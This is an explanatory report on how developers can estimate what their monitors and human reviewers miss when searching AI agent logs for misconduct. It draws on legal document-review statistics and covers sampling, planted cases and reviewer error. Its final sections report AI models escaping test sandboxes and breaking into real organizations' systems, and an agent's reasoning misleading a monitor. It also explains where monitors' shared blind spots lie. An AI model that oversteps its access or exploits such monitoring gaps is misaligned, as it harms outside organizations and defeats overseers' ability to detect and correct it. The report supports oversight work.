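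This test never missed its target in Repke and colleagues' comparison. They appear to have used the ranked version, since their simulated reviewers read in ranked order throughout. Their result is therefore good evidence that the assumption holds in systematic reviews with prevalence above 1%, but it doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds for agent logs. The QBCB rule missed an 80% target in 1% of their runs.

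Both methods far overshot the 80% target, with mean recall of 98% for the hypergeometric test and 97% for QBCB. Reviewers read 23% and 42%, respectively, of the records that remained after the ideal stopping point. The QBCB figure excludes the random search for relevant records, which would have required reading 300 records on average. Repke and colleagues found that lowering the confidence level was a fairly safe way to reduce overshoot.

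Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit on the reading that any valid test requires, even one that uses all the verdicts so far to choose each document. Suppose a test must rule out m or more missed cases among N unread transcripts with 95% confidence, and must pass at least 95% of the time when there are no missed cases. When there are none, reviewers must then read at least 0.9 × N/m transcripts on average. For 24 cases among 950,000 transcripts, that is about 36,000 transcripts, or 3,600 hours of reading, compared with 111,000 transcripts for simple random sampling. To get below that limit, a developer has to assume something about how the monitor ranks the cases that have not yet been found.

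## Checking the transcripts nobody read

A developer that stops reading without a guarantee fixed in advance can still estimate afterward how many cases it missed. Legal reviewers usually do this with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents nobody had read. The test is simple and valid, but cases are so rare in agent logs that a sample of practical size provides very little information about recall. Weighted sampling, a second monitor and planted cases can all provide more information for the same reading time, but they require assumptions about the monitors or about the cases that haven't been found.

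### The elusion test

Elusion is the share of the unread transcripts that are concerning. The test has four steps:

1. After the review stops, draw n transcripts at random from the U unread ones.
2. Have people read them and count the concerning ones, x.
3. Estimate elusion as x/n, and the number of missed cases as M = U × x/n.
4. If the review found F cases, estimate recall as F/(F + M).

As Lewis and colleagues warn, the sample should be a fresh one, not one that also helped decide when to stop.

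A low elusion figure means little by itself. Grossman and Cormack point out that if 1% of a collection is relevant, a review that finds nothing still has an elusion of only 1%. In the invented example, where 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts are concerning, a developer that read nothing could report an elusion of 0.01%.

Some lawyers also assume that 5% elusion means 95% recall. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, give a counterexample with a million documents. The review finds 55,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000, of which 5%, or 45,000, are relevant. Recall is therefore 55,000 out of 100,000, or 55%.

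The estimate is also imprecise when the sample contains only a few cases. In a lawsuit between Deal Genius and O2COOL, reported by FindLaw, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. That scales up to about 490 missed documents, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 1,800.

*Introducing "ei-Recall"* (e-Discovery Team, 2015) proposes carrying this uncertainty into recall by converting the elusion interval into a recall range. Ahmadia and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a collection of 500,000 documents has an estimated 10,000 relevant ones. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains 10 relevant ones, which gives an estimated recall of 67% and a range from 41% to 83%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes the total of 10,000 is exact, when it was also estimated from a sample.

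Small samples also tend to make the review look better than it is. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes a search with a true recall of 25%, checked by sampling 100 documents from the retrieved set and 100 from the rest. The average estimate is 31%, partly because about one sample in 20 contains no missed documents and gives an estimate of 100%. Webber warns that people who evaluate their own searches this way have an incentive to keep the sample small, because a small sample is less likely to include something they missed.

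### When the sample contains no cases

For agent logs, the sample will most likely contain no cases. That limits how many there can be among the unread transcripts, but doesn't rule them out.

If a share p of the unread transcripts is concerning, the chance that n random ones include no cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

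The same formula appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, which deals with small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Grossman and Cormack give a slightly higher limit, 0.23% rather than 0.19% for a sample of 1,600. They use a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end and so replaces the 3 with about 3.7.

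Suppose the developer in the invented example has read the top 50,000 transcripts and found 95 cases. It then reads 3,000 of the other 950,000 at random, which takes 300 hours, and finds no more cases. Elusion could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 950 missed cases, so recall could be as low as 95/(95 + 950), or 9%. True recall is 95%, but the developer can't tell that from this sample.

A sample that contained a case would be even more misleading. Finding one case in 3,000 transcripts scales up to 317 missed cases and an estimated recall of 23%. If five cases remained in the unread transcripts, the test would therefore give an estimate of 100% about 98% of the time and 23% or lower the rest of the time.

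The table shows how large a sample containing no cases must be to be informative. It uses the more exact formula (1 − n/U)^M for the chance of missing all M cases. The added accuracy matters once the sample is a sizable part of the unread transcripts.

| Random transcripts read, no finds | Missed cases still possible | Lowest possible recall | Chance of an empty sample when 5 cases remain |
|---|---|---|---|
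| 3,000 | 947 | 9% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 283 | 25% | 95% |
| 30,000 | 93 | 51% | 85% |
| 111,500 | 23 | 81% | 54% |

The last row shows when the developer can rule out recall below 80%. As with the hypergeometric test in the previous section, reaching that point takes more than twice as much reading as the search itself, and even more if the sample contains a case.

This problem also occurs outside law. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam describe two reviews of public health research, each with more than 800,000 documents, in which researchers sampled the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones remained. The sample size they needed depended heavily on how common they assumed relevant documents to be, which was what they were trying to find out.

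### Cases that people read and dismissed

An elusion sample covers only the transcripts nobody read. If a reviewer read a concerning transcript and dismissed it, the test counts it as harmless.

Ignoring reviewers' errors can greatly inflate a recall estimate. The law firm Redgrave's test on opioid documents, described earlier, included a conventional review by a team of 24 people. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the team's own elusion sample indicated 100% recall, but an expert's reading of a random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. The unread documents probably did contain very few relevant ones. Most of the loss came from relevant documents that the reviewers had seen and rejected.

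*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, cites a 2024 comparison that found the same problem. In five instances, an elusion-based method estimated recall to be 16 to 36 percentage points higher than did a method that also sampled the documents people had read. Its author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

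Grossman and Cormack's remedy is to sample each group separately: 400 documents that the review marked relevant, 400 that people read and rejected, and 1,600 that the software excluded. Someone then judges all 2,400 in shuffled order, without knowing which group each came from.

Those sample sizes are far too small for agent logs. In the invented example, reviewers would have read and rejected 49,905 transcripts. If a second reader checked 400 of them and found no errors, the reviewers could still have wrongly dismissed about 370 cases, nearly four times as many as they found.

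### Sampling more where the monitor is more suspicious

A simple random sample of the unread transcripts doesn't use the monitor's scores. If the scores are still informative among these lower-ranked transcripts, the developer can learn more by sampling the higher-scoring ones at a higher rate and weighting the results to compensate.

The developer divides the unread transcripts into groups, or strata, by score. If stratum s contains N_s transcripts, and people read n_s of them at random and find x_s cases, the estimated number of missed cases is:

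M = sum over all strata of N_s × x_s / n_s

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from the previous section, with one selection probability for each stratum, so each case found in stratum s counts as N_s/n_s cases. Every unread transcript must have some chance of selection, because the estimate misses any cases in a stratum that nobody samples.

Webber notes that stratifying helps when prevalence differs between strata. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam report that Horvitz–Thompson weighting had given more accurate estimates of prevalence than uniform sampling. They also describe S-CAL, a method for very large collections that samples more thinly further down the ranking.

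To see how much this could help, suppose that four of the five remaining cases are in the next 100,000 transcripts of the ranking and one is in the last 850,000. The developer can read 100,000 more. It could draw them evenly from all 950,000, or take 50,000 from each stratum. The table compares the two plans, using the standard deviation as the typical error.

| Measure | Even sample | Weighted sample |
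|---|---|---|
| Cases it finds on average | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Weight of a find in the upper stratum | 9.5 | 2 |
| Weight of a find in the lower stratum | 9.5 | 17 |
| Typical error in the estimate of missed cases | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Missed cases still possible if there are no finds | 26 | 49 |

The weighted sample finds four times as many cases and gives a somewhat better estimate. But if it finds none, the upper limit on missed cases is nearly twice as high, because the monitor might have placed every remaining case in the lower stratum, where people read only one transcript in 17. The limit has to allow for that unless the developer is willing to assume it didn't happen.

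Weighting the sample toward higher scores improves the estimate if the monitor ranks the missed cases reasonably well, but weakens the worst-case limit if it doesn't. A developer worried about blind spots should therefore keep a substantial part of its sample for the lowest-scoring transcripts, even though it will rarely find anything there.

There is also a trade-off between finding cases and measuring how common they are. Reading the whole upper stratum would take the same 100,000 reads and find all four cases in it, but it would provide no evidence about the other 850,000 transcripts.

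### Comparing two monitors

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the second catch includes half of the marked fish, it probably includes about half of all the fish. A developer can use the same method with two monitors by having people read the transcripts each one ranks highest.

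Suppose reviewers confirm a cases from the first monitor's list and b from the second's, and m cases appear on both. The second monitor caught m of the first one's a cases, so its recall is about m/a. The estimated total is then:

b ÷ (m/a) = a × b / m

In the invented example, the first monitor's top 10,000 transcripts contain 80 of the 100 cases. Suppose a second monitor's top 10,000 contain 60. If the monitors' errors are independent, about 48 cases will be on both lists, and the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100, the correct number. Reviewers would have found 92 different cases and would estimate that about 8 were missing. Reading both lists takes at most 2,000 hours, far less than a useful elusion sample.

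But two monitors are unlikely to make independent errors, especially if both are language models with similar training. Suppose neither can detect 10 of the 100 cases, and their errors on the other 90 are independent. The lists would then share about 53 cases, and the estimated total would be about 91. Reviewers would have found 87 cases and would estimate that they had missed about 4, when they had missed 13.

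Shared blind spots make the method underestimate the number of missed cases because it tests the second monitor only on cases that the first one found. If those are the easy cases, the second monitor does better on them than on cases in general. Misconduct that neither monitor can detect doesn't affect any of the three counts, so the estimate is the same however many such cases there are.

The estimate can also be too high if one monitor does well on the cases the other misses, because the overlap is then small. If the monitors find 80 and 60 cases with only 40 in common, the estimate is 120. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, so it makes sense to pair monitors that work differently, such as one that reads the agent's reasoning and one that sees only its actions. But both might still miss the same subtle cases.

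With more than two monitors, a developer can use an estimator that allows for some cases being harder to find than others. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, build one into an active learning system with an ensemble of models. In its basic form, Chao's estimator uses the number of cases that exactly one model found, f₁, and the number that exactly two found, f₂:

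estimated missed cases = f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If 12 cases had one finder and 9 had two, for example, the estimate would be 144/18 = 8 missed cases. When many cases have only one finder, there are probably others with none. Bron and colleagues report that their stopping rule performed well in simulations on several datasets. For agent logs, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum, because cases that no model can detect don't affect the counts.

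Capture-recapture avoids the problem of shared blind spots if one of the two samples is random, since random selection doesn't depend on how suspicious a transcript looks. But reviewers would then again have to read many transcripts to find rare cases.

### Planted cases

Because real cases are scarce, a developer can construct some concerning transcripts, mix them with the real transcripts before the first filter, and count how many reach a reviewer who recognizes them. If reviewers catch c of k planted cases, the estimated recall for cases of that kind is c/k.

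The rarity of real cases doesn't matter when the developer plants test cases. Under the quantile rules in the previous section, showing 80% recall with 95% confidence required 14 randomly sampled cases, and finding them took about 14,000 hours of reading. The same arithmetic applies to planted cases, but the developer only has to write 14 transcripts and check that the pipeline catches them all. To show 95% recall with the same confidence, the developer would need to plant 59 cases, and the pipeline would have to catch all of them.

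The weakness of planted cases is that they reflect what the developer thought of, whereas the 14 real cases were a random selection from everything there was to find. In the earlier variation on the invented example, recall was 95% for most cases but 20% for one kind, and 80% overall. Planted cases modeled on the first group would give an estimate of 95%, and planting more of them would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 80%.

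Planted cases can also be too easy, since a real case may be one wrong command in a very long run. Some precautions should help:

- Start from real logs, and insert or alter a few actions instead of writing a whole transcript.
- Vary past incidents, including ones that the monitor missed at the time.
- Have people who didn't build the monitor write some of the cases.
- Don't tell reviewers which transcripts are planted, and remove the planted ones before training a classifier or counting finds.

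The developer should report recall separately for each kind of case it planted. A single average depends on the mix of cases the developer chose to plant, and including many easy ones will make the pipeline look good. Planted cases are most useful for showing that a pipeline fails. If reviewers catch only 3 out of 20 planted deletions, the developer knows it has a problem with deletions, whatever else is in the logs. Some AI developers have run tests of this kind, though with few planted cases.

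### When there may be nothing to find

So far, the example has assumed that there are cases to find. A developer might instead read its top 50,000 transcripts, find no cases, and want to know whether any exist. Recall can't answer this, because it is undefined (0/0) if there are no cases and 0% if there are any in the unread transcripts.

An **elusion sample** can still put an upper limit on the number of missed cases. If 3,000 random transcripts turn up none, we can be 95% confident that there are at most 947 among the 950,000 unread ones. But no sample of reasonable size can show that there are none, because ruling out even a single case with the same confidence would require reading 95% of the unread transcripts, or 902,500. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries in a city. Reports of no burglaries from 99% of residents are much stronger evidence that there were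 none than the same reports from 10%, but neither proves it.

If reviewers find no missed cases in a **weighted sample**, the estimate of missed cases is zero, and the usual formula also gives a margin of error of zero, which looks like certainty. Webber points out this flaw in the standard approximation. The developer should instead use the worst-case limit, which will be higher than for an even sample of the same size unless the developer trusts the monitor's ranking.

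**Capture and recapture** provides no information here, because a, b and m are all zero. When two monitors both find nothing, they may both be right, or they may both be missing the same problems.

Planted cases can still be used to estimate recall, because they don't depend on real ones. If the pipeline catches a share r of some kind of case, and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all of M real cases is (1 − r)^M. At 80% recall, it would miss a single case 20% of the time but two cases only 4% of the time, so finding nothing would be good evidence against two or more cases of that kind. At 95% recall, it would miss a single case only 5% of the time, so finding nothing would be good evidence against even one. But the errors might not be independent. If an agent used the same trick in ten runs, the pipeline could easily miss all ten for the same reason.

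When relevant documents are rare, Grossman and Cormack also recommend searching the discarded documents for specific things the review might have missed. They compare this to audit sampling in accounting. For agent logs, someone could search all the unread transcripts for commands that delete a database, whatever score the monitor gave each transcript. One confirmed case would disprove the claim that there were none. Finding nothing would be evidence only about the commands the search covered.

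Medical researchers face the same question when a drug trial reports no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the trial studied and for how long. For agent transcripts, planted cases help show how thorough detection was, and the number of transcripts covered gives the scale. A developer whose pipeline caught all 59 planted deletions and found no real ones in a million transcripts can reasonably say that unauthorized deletions like those are absent or very rare. The developer has only the random sample as evidence about kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to plant or search for, and that sample can't rule out hundreds of cases.

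## What human reviewers miss

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognize every concerning transcript they read. If reviewers read 95% of the concerning transcripts and recognize 80% of those, they find 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of all cases. In the invented example, where 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts are concerning, a team that read the top 50,000 in the queue would find 76 cases, dismiss 19 and leave 5 unread.

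If a million transcripts contain 100 cases of misbehavior, and reviewers read far enough down the queue to see 95 of them but recognize only 80% of those, they find 76. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) calls the 95% system recall and the 76% end-to-end recall. Reading further down the queue can't make up for the cases that reviewers dismiss, so even if the same team read all million transcripts, it would find only 80 of the 100 cases.

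### How often legal reviewers agree

The best evidence on reviewers' accuracy comes from law. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) studied a document review for a US government investigation of Verizon's purchase of MCI. The review took 225 attorneys about four months and cost $13.6 million. Roughly two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers reassessed a random sample of 5,000 of the documents without seeing the original decisions.

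The two teams gave the same verdict on 70% of the documents, but mostly on ones that neither thought relevant. Of the 2,067 documents that at least one team marked relevant, both teams marked only 580, or 28%. For agent logs, the overall agreement rate would be even less informative. If two reviewers each flagged 100 of the million transcripts, with no overlap, they would still agree on 99.98% of them.

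Of the documents the original attorneys had marked relevant, one team agreed on 49% and the other on 54%. These figures don't show who was right. A senior Verizon lawyer, who also co-wrote the study, settled the 1,487 disagreements between the teams and sided with each about half the time.

Grossman and Cormack's 2011 comparison, which used five mock legal requests for Enron emails, had a better standard because a senior lawyer ruled on the verdicts that the competing search teams had appealed. Against that standard, human reviewers averaged 59% recall and 32% precision, while two teams using technology-assisted review averaged 77% recall and 85% precision. The difference in recall was not statistically significant. Cormack led one of the two teams, and critics objected that the senior lawyer's rulings were not blind.

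Few of the human misses were debatable. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant emails that professional reviewers had rejected, and judged that 65% of the rejections were plain errors, 31% came from misreading the guidelines and 4% were debatable. For example, a reviewer looking for emails about fantasy football rejected one that asked a colleague to pay his fantasy football dues.

An expert who knows the material can do much better. Roger Christman, an archivist for the state of Virginia, had sorted 401,960 emails from a former governor's office. At least two years later, he judged 2,798 of them again for Cormack and Grossman without seeing his earlier verdicts. He then settled 901 conflicts in a third blind round. Measured against those final verdicts, his original review averaged 95% recall and 83% precision across three questions. But the final verdicts were also Christman's, so any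 misunderstanding he repeated each time would not count as an error.

No published study appears to have measured how well people recognize misconduct in agent logs. The 80% in the example is an assumption that falls between the legal reviewers' 59% and Christman's 95%.

### When cases are rare

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches of baggage X-rays and mammograms, including searches by professionals.

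*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they wanted stronger evidence before reporting a rare one. This shift toward caution was larger when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

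No published study appears to have tested whether the effect carries over to reading agent logs, but there are reasons to expect it. Most of the experiments used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and prevalence is even lower in the invented example, at 0.8% in the top 10,000 transcripts and about 0.04% in the next 40,000. People also seem to give up a search sooner when targets are rare, and a reviewer could easily do the same by skimming the rest of a long log.

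But log reviewers also have to judge conduct, and rarity can have the opposite effect on judgments. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include more doubtful examples in it. Cormack and Grossman cite similar evidence from document review, where reviewers who see a higher proportion of relevant documents are less likely to mark them relevant. A log reviewer who has seen nothing serious for a week might therefore start flagging trivial link-shortener tricks and still overlook a deletion deep in a long run.

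### How reviewer errors distort an audit

Reviewers also miss cases in audit samples, which can make estimated recall too high. Suppose a team in the invented example stops after the top 10,000 transcripts, which contain 80 of the 100 cases, and recognizes 64 of them (80%). The team then reads a random sample of the other 990,000 transcripts to estimate how many cases remain. The true number is 20, but if the team again recognizes 80% of cases, its estimate will average 16. It would then put recall at 64/(64 + 16) = 80%, although it found only 64% of the cases.

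The recognition rate cancels out because it reduces both numbers by the same proportion, so the audit measures only how well the monitor ranked the cases.

The table shows four versions of this audit, assuming that the sample is perfectly representative and that someone has confirmed every find in the queue.

| Recognized in the queue | Recognized in the audit | False alarms in the audit | Estimated missed cases | Estimated recall | True recall |
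|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | None | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | None | 16 | 80% | 64% |
| 80% | 50% | None | 10 | 86% | 64% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,006 | 6% | 64% |

The third row shows what could happen if the low-prevalence effect applies to logs. Only one transcript in 49,500 is concerning in the audit, compared with one in 125 in the queue. Reviewers might therefore miss more of the concerning transcripts in the audit, which would make the review look better than it is. Mixing audit transcripts into the ordinary queue without labeling them should reduce this problem.

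False alarms have the opposite effect, and it can be much larger. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, discuss the bias that reviewers' errors introduce into estimates of prevalence. If p is the true prevalence, α the share of harmless transcripts that reviewers wrongly flag, and β the share of concerning ones they dismiss, then:

measured prevalence − true prevalence = α(1 − p) − βp

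When p is very small, the first term dominates. In the fourth row, one false alarm per 1,000 harmless transcripts adds about 990 nonexistent cases to the estimate. Reviewer errors had a similar effect in the 2009 TREC evaluation. Cormack and Grossman report that the estimated recall of the best searches on four topics rose from less than 20% to about 80% after a senior lawyer corrected the first reviewers' mistakes.

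A developer should therefore have a second person check everything that the audit readers flag. This takes little work, since a sample of 10,000 would produce only about ten false alarms at that rate. But it removes only false alarms, which make the review look worse than it is. Real cases that the audit readers dismissed are still missing from the estimate.

Missed cases also weaken the evidence from a sample with no finds. In the previous section, 3,000 random transcripts without a find put an upper limit of 947 on the number of missed cases. If readers recognize only 80% of cases, that limit rises to about 1,180. The guaranteed stopping rules have a similar gap. They rely on random cases that readers have recognized, so their guarantees don't cover kinds of misconduct that readers never recognize.

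### Why transcripts are hard to judge

Length is the most obvious difficulty. Roitblat and colleagues report that assessors in one legal evaluation judged about 21.5 documents an hour. In the invented example, a reviewer checks ten transcripts an hour, which leaves six minutes for each. At 250 words a minute, the reviewer could read 1,500 words in that time, or 1.5% of a 100,000-word log. Reading the whole log would take almost seven hours.

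The log may also lack context the reviewer needs. To judge whether a deletion was misconduct, a reviewer may need to know about a company policy or a permission the user gave in another conversation. Few of the 225 attorneys in the Verizon review knew much about the business issues involved, whereas Christman was judging records in his own field. A reviewer who doesn't know what a technical command does also can't tell whether it exceeded the task.

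Finally, the **agent's own account** offers an innocent explanation where a reviewer would look for one. An agent's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 incident, and it could mislead people too, though there seems to be no published test of this. Reviewers could look at the actions and their results before reading the explanation. The explanation is still worth reading, since it sometimes contains the only clear admission of harm.

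### Second readers

If two readers each recognize 80% of cases and their errors are independent, together they will recognize 96%. Real readers' errors overlap, and in the Verizon study the two teams together marked 72% of the documents that the original attorneys had marked relevant, compared with the 76% expected if their errors were independent. The two teams together also marked many more documents overall, so someone would have to settle more disagreements.

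Evidence from visual search is mixed on whether having two people search reduces the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which it did and another in which it didn't.

Cormack and Grossman tested a less laborious method, in which a second reader judges only the documents where the first reader's verdict differs from the software's. They simulated it on 49 search topics using verdicts from two sets of assessors. The software brought 94% of the relevant documents to the first reader, but end-to-end recall was only 55% after that reader's verdicts. The second reader raised recall to 64% with about 3% more reading.

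That saving depends on the software usually being right. Cormack and Grossman assumed the software judged everything before the knee, the bend in the gain curve, to be relevant. In the invented example, the knee comes after 10,000 transcripts and the first reader would reject 9,936 of them, so a second reader would have to reread nearly all 10,000.

Rereading the rejected transcripts could still be worthwhile. It would take about 1,000 hours and, if the two readers' errors are independent, find about 13 of the 16 dismissed cases, or one every 78 hours. Reading the next 40,000 transcripts instead would take 4,000 hours and find 12 cases, or one every 333 hours. If the second reader recognized only 40% of the dismissed cases, because they are harder than average, rereading would still take only about 155 hours per case. A developer with a classifier trained on the verdicts could save more time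 by starting with the rejected transcripts that score highest.

A developer that doesn't have the resources for this can have a second person reread a random sample, but that mainly helps estimate how many real cases the first reader missed. Grossman and Cormack warn that recall of about 70% is close to the best that even a full manual review can achieve when measured against another reviewer's verdicts. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that the first reader missed 30% of the real cases, since some of the second reader's verdicts will be wrong.

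### Known cases in the queue

Planted cases can test reviewers as well as the monitor. If a developer puts 20 known cases directly into the reading queue and reviewers recognize 16, their recognition rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. Dividing the 64 cases found in the queue by 0.8 gives an estimate of 80 cases among the transcripts reviewers read, provided that the planted cases are as hard to recognize as the real ones.

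Mixing in cases with known answers may also make reviewers more alert. Becker and colleagues had students search displays of letters for rare targets, and added extra displays that always contained a target and revealed it after each answer. In one experiment, the extra displays raised detection of targets in the regular displays from 68% to 76% without a significant increase in false alarms.

In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students got better at detecting that letter but not the other. Eye-tracking results suggested that this was because the extra displays drew people's attention to features of the letter that appeared in them most often. Planted deletions might therefore help reviewers notice deletions but not other misconduct.

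The experiments also used one extra display for every three to five ordinary ones. At that rate, a queue of 10,000 transcripts would need 2,000 or more planted cases, and it's unclear whether a few dozen would have any effect. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each scan.

### Hidden scores and machine summaries

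A reviewer who sees that the monitor gave a transcript a suspicion score of 5 may read it less carefully than one who sees a score of 95. Hiding the score makes the verdict more independent, but reviewers can still guess it if they read transcripts in order of score, so the developer should shuffle each batch. If the monitor's comments are hidden too, reviewers lose what may be a pointer to the suspicious step in a very long log. As a compromise, reviewers can record a first verdict, then see the comments and revise it. The developer should keep both verdicts, because the changes show how much the monitor influences reviewers.

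Machine summaries could save much more time, but we don't know whether they improve recall. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people reviewing agent logs with and without a model's help.

Suppose a summary cuts reading time from six minutes to two, so that 1,000 hours of review covers the top 30,000 transcripts instead of the top 10,000. If cases are spread evenly within each part of the queue, reviewers would receive summaries of 87.5 cases on average, instead of full logs of 80. If they recognize 90% of cases when the summary includes the decisive detail and none when it doesn't, the summaries would have to include that detail about 81% of the time to match the 64 cases reviewers would find from full logs.

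Summaries may mislead reviewers in the cases that matter most. A summarizer that is similar to the monitor may overlook the same misconduct. It may also repeat the agent's explanation as fact, but reviewers can reduce this risk by using summaries that list the agent's actions separately from its reasons and link each claim to a step in the log. To measure what summaries leave out, the developer can give one group of reviewers the full logs of known cases of misconduct and another group only the summaries, then compare how many cases each group recognizes.

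## How AI developers have reviewed their agents' logs

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures from reviews of their own models' logs. The collections ran to hundreds of millions of transcripts, and automated systems did nearly all the reading. Where the companies reported how many transcripts people read, the number ranged from a few dozen to about a thousand. Anthropic also disclosed cases that its reviews had missed, which makes its reports more useful for judging how well such reviews work.

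### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the agents its staff use for programming. The monitor, which was GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, receives everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. It covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic.

According to IT Brief UK, the system monitored tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of these conversations came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming.

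At ten transcripts an hour, reading 1,000 alerts would take 100 hours, or less than an hour per working day. If there were 30 million runs, people saw one in 30,000. In the invented example, where 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts are concerning, the same share would be 33 transcripts, so recall could be at most 33% even if all 33 were concerning. OpenAI's recall could be higher if concerning runs are rarer there, but nobody can tell from the number of alerts.

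The absence of top-severity cases also reflects how the monitor rated the transcripts. A person would still have seen a serious case that the monitor rated as moderate, but probably nobody would have seen one that it rated as harmless.

OpenAI's main evidence of recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others they had not reported. This measures recall only on cases that employees noticed. As GovAI points out, it is weak evidence of overall recall if employees notice only the obvious ones.

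Suppose there are 100 cases, of which 30 are obvious and 70 are subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, so its recall is 44%. Employees report ten cases, all obvious, and the monitor flagged all ten. The capture-recapture formula would estimate a total of 44 × 10 / 10 = 44 cases, which would imply that the monitor missed none, when it actually missed 56.

Ten reports are also too few to estimate recall precisely. Even if the ten reported cases were a random sample of all 100, catching all ten would show with 95% confidence only that recall was at least 74%.

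The comparison is still useful because employees' reports are a partly independent check on the monitor. Employees can notice an agent's misconduct through its effects on their work, without reading the log. If the monitor had missed several of the incidents they reported, OpenAI would have known there was a problem.

### Anthropic's search for break-ins

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations'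 systems.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Reading every run would have taken people about 14,100 hours, but Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the day after it began searching. A search can be this fast when the cases are severe and the searchers know what they are looking for.

Nobody had been looking for such incidents before then. The earliest of the three happened in April, and Anthropic says the two affected organizations it had managed to reach had not detected the activity either. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

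thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, raises the same objection to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would probably reveal serious misalignment. The post overstates one point by treating all 141,006 runs as having had open internet access, when Anthropic said only that Claude could have obtained it. But the objection doesn't depend on that number, since Anthropic started its review in response to another company's incident.

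### The incident outside the collection

The July review missed an incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering files for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. When Anthropic scanned them, it found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

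Reviewers missed the January run because it was not in the collection of 141,006. They could have read every transcript there, in any order, without finding it. Neither a stopping rule with a 95% guarantee nor an elusion sample would have helped, because both draw their random cases from the same collection.

The recall of the whole process is therefore a product of three shares:

overall recall = share of cases in the collection × share of those that the monitor brings to a reviewer × share of those that the reviewer recognizes

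Even if the July review was perfect at the last two steps, it found only three of the four incidents now known. Most of the methods from legal review improve or measure the monitor's share, and the previous section covered the reviewer's share. To check the first share, a developer needs a list of runs that doesn't come from the search, such as billing records or the test servers' records of what they ran.

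Network logs would provide another check, because they record any connection from a supposedly sealed test environment to an outside address, whatever the agent wrote and whether or not anyone collected its transcript. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Casar asked whether anyone had collected these logs and who was responsible for reading them. In the same letter, Casar asked which time period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later.

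### From 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the collection to roughly 481 million transcripts. It included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as many non-cyber tests, training environments, and logs of agents that other agents had started. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

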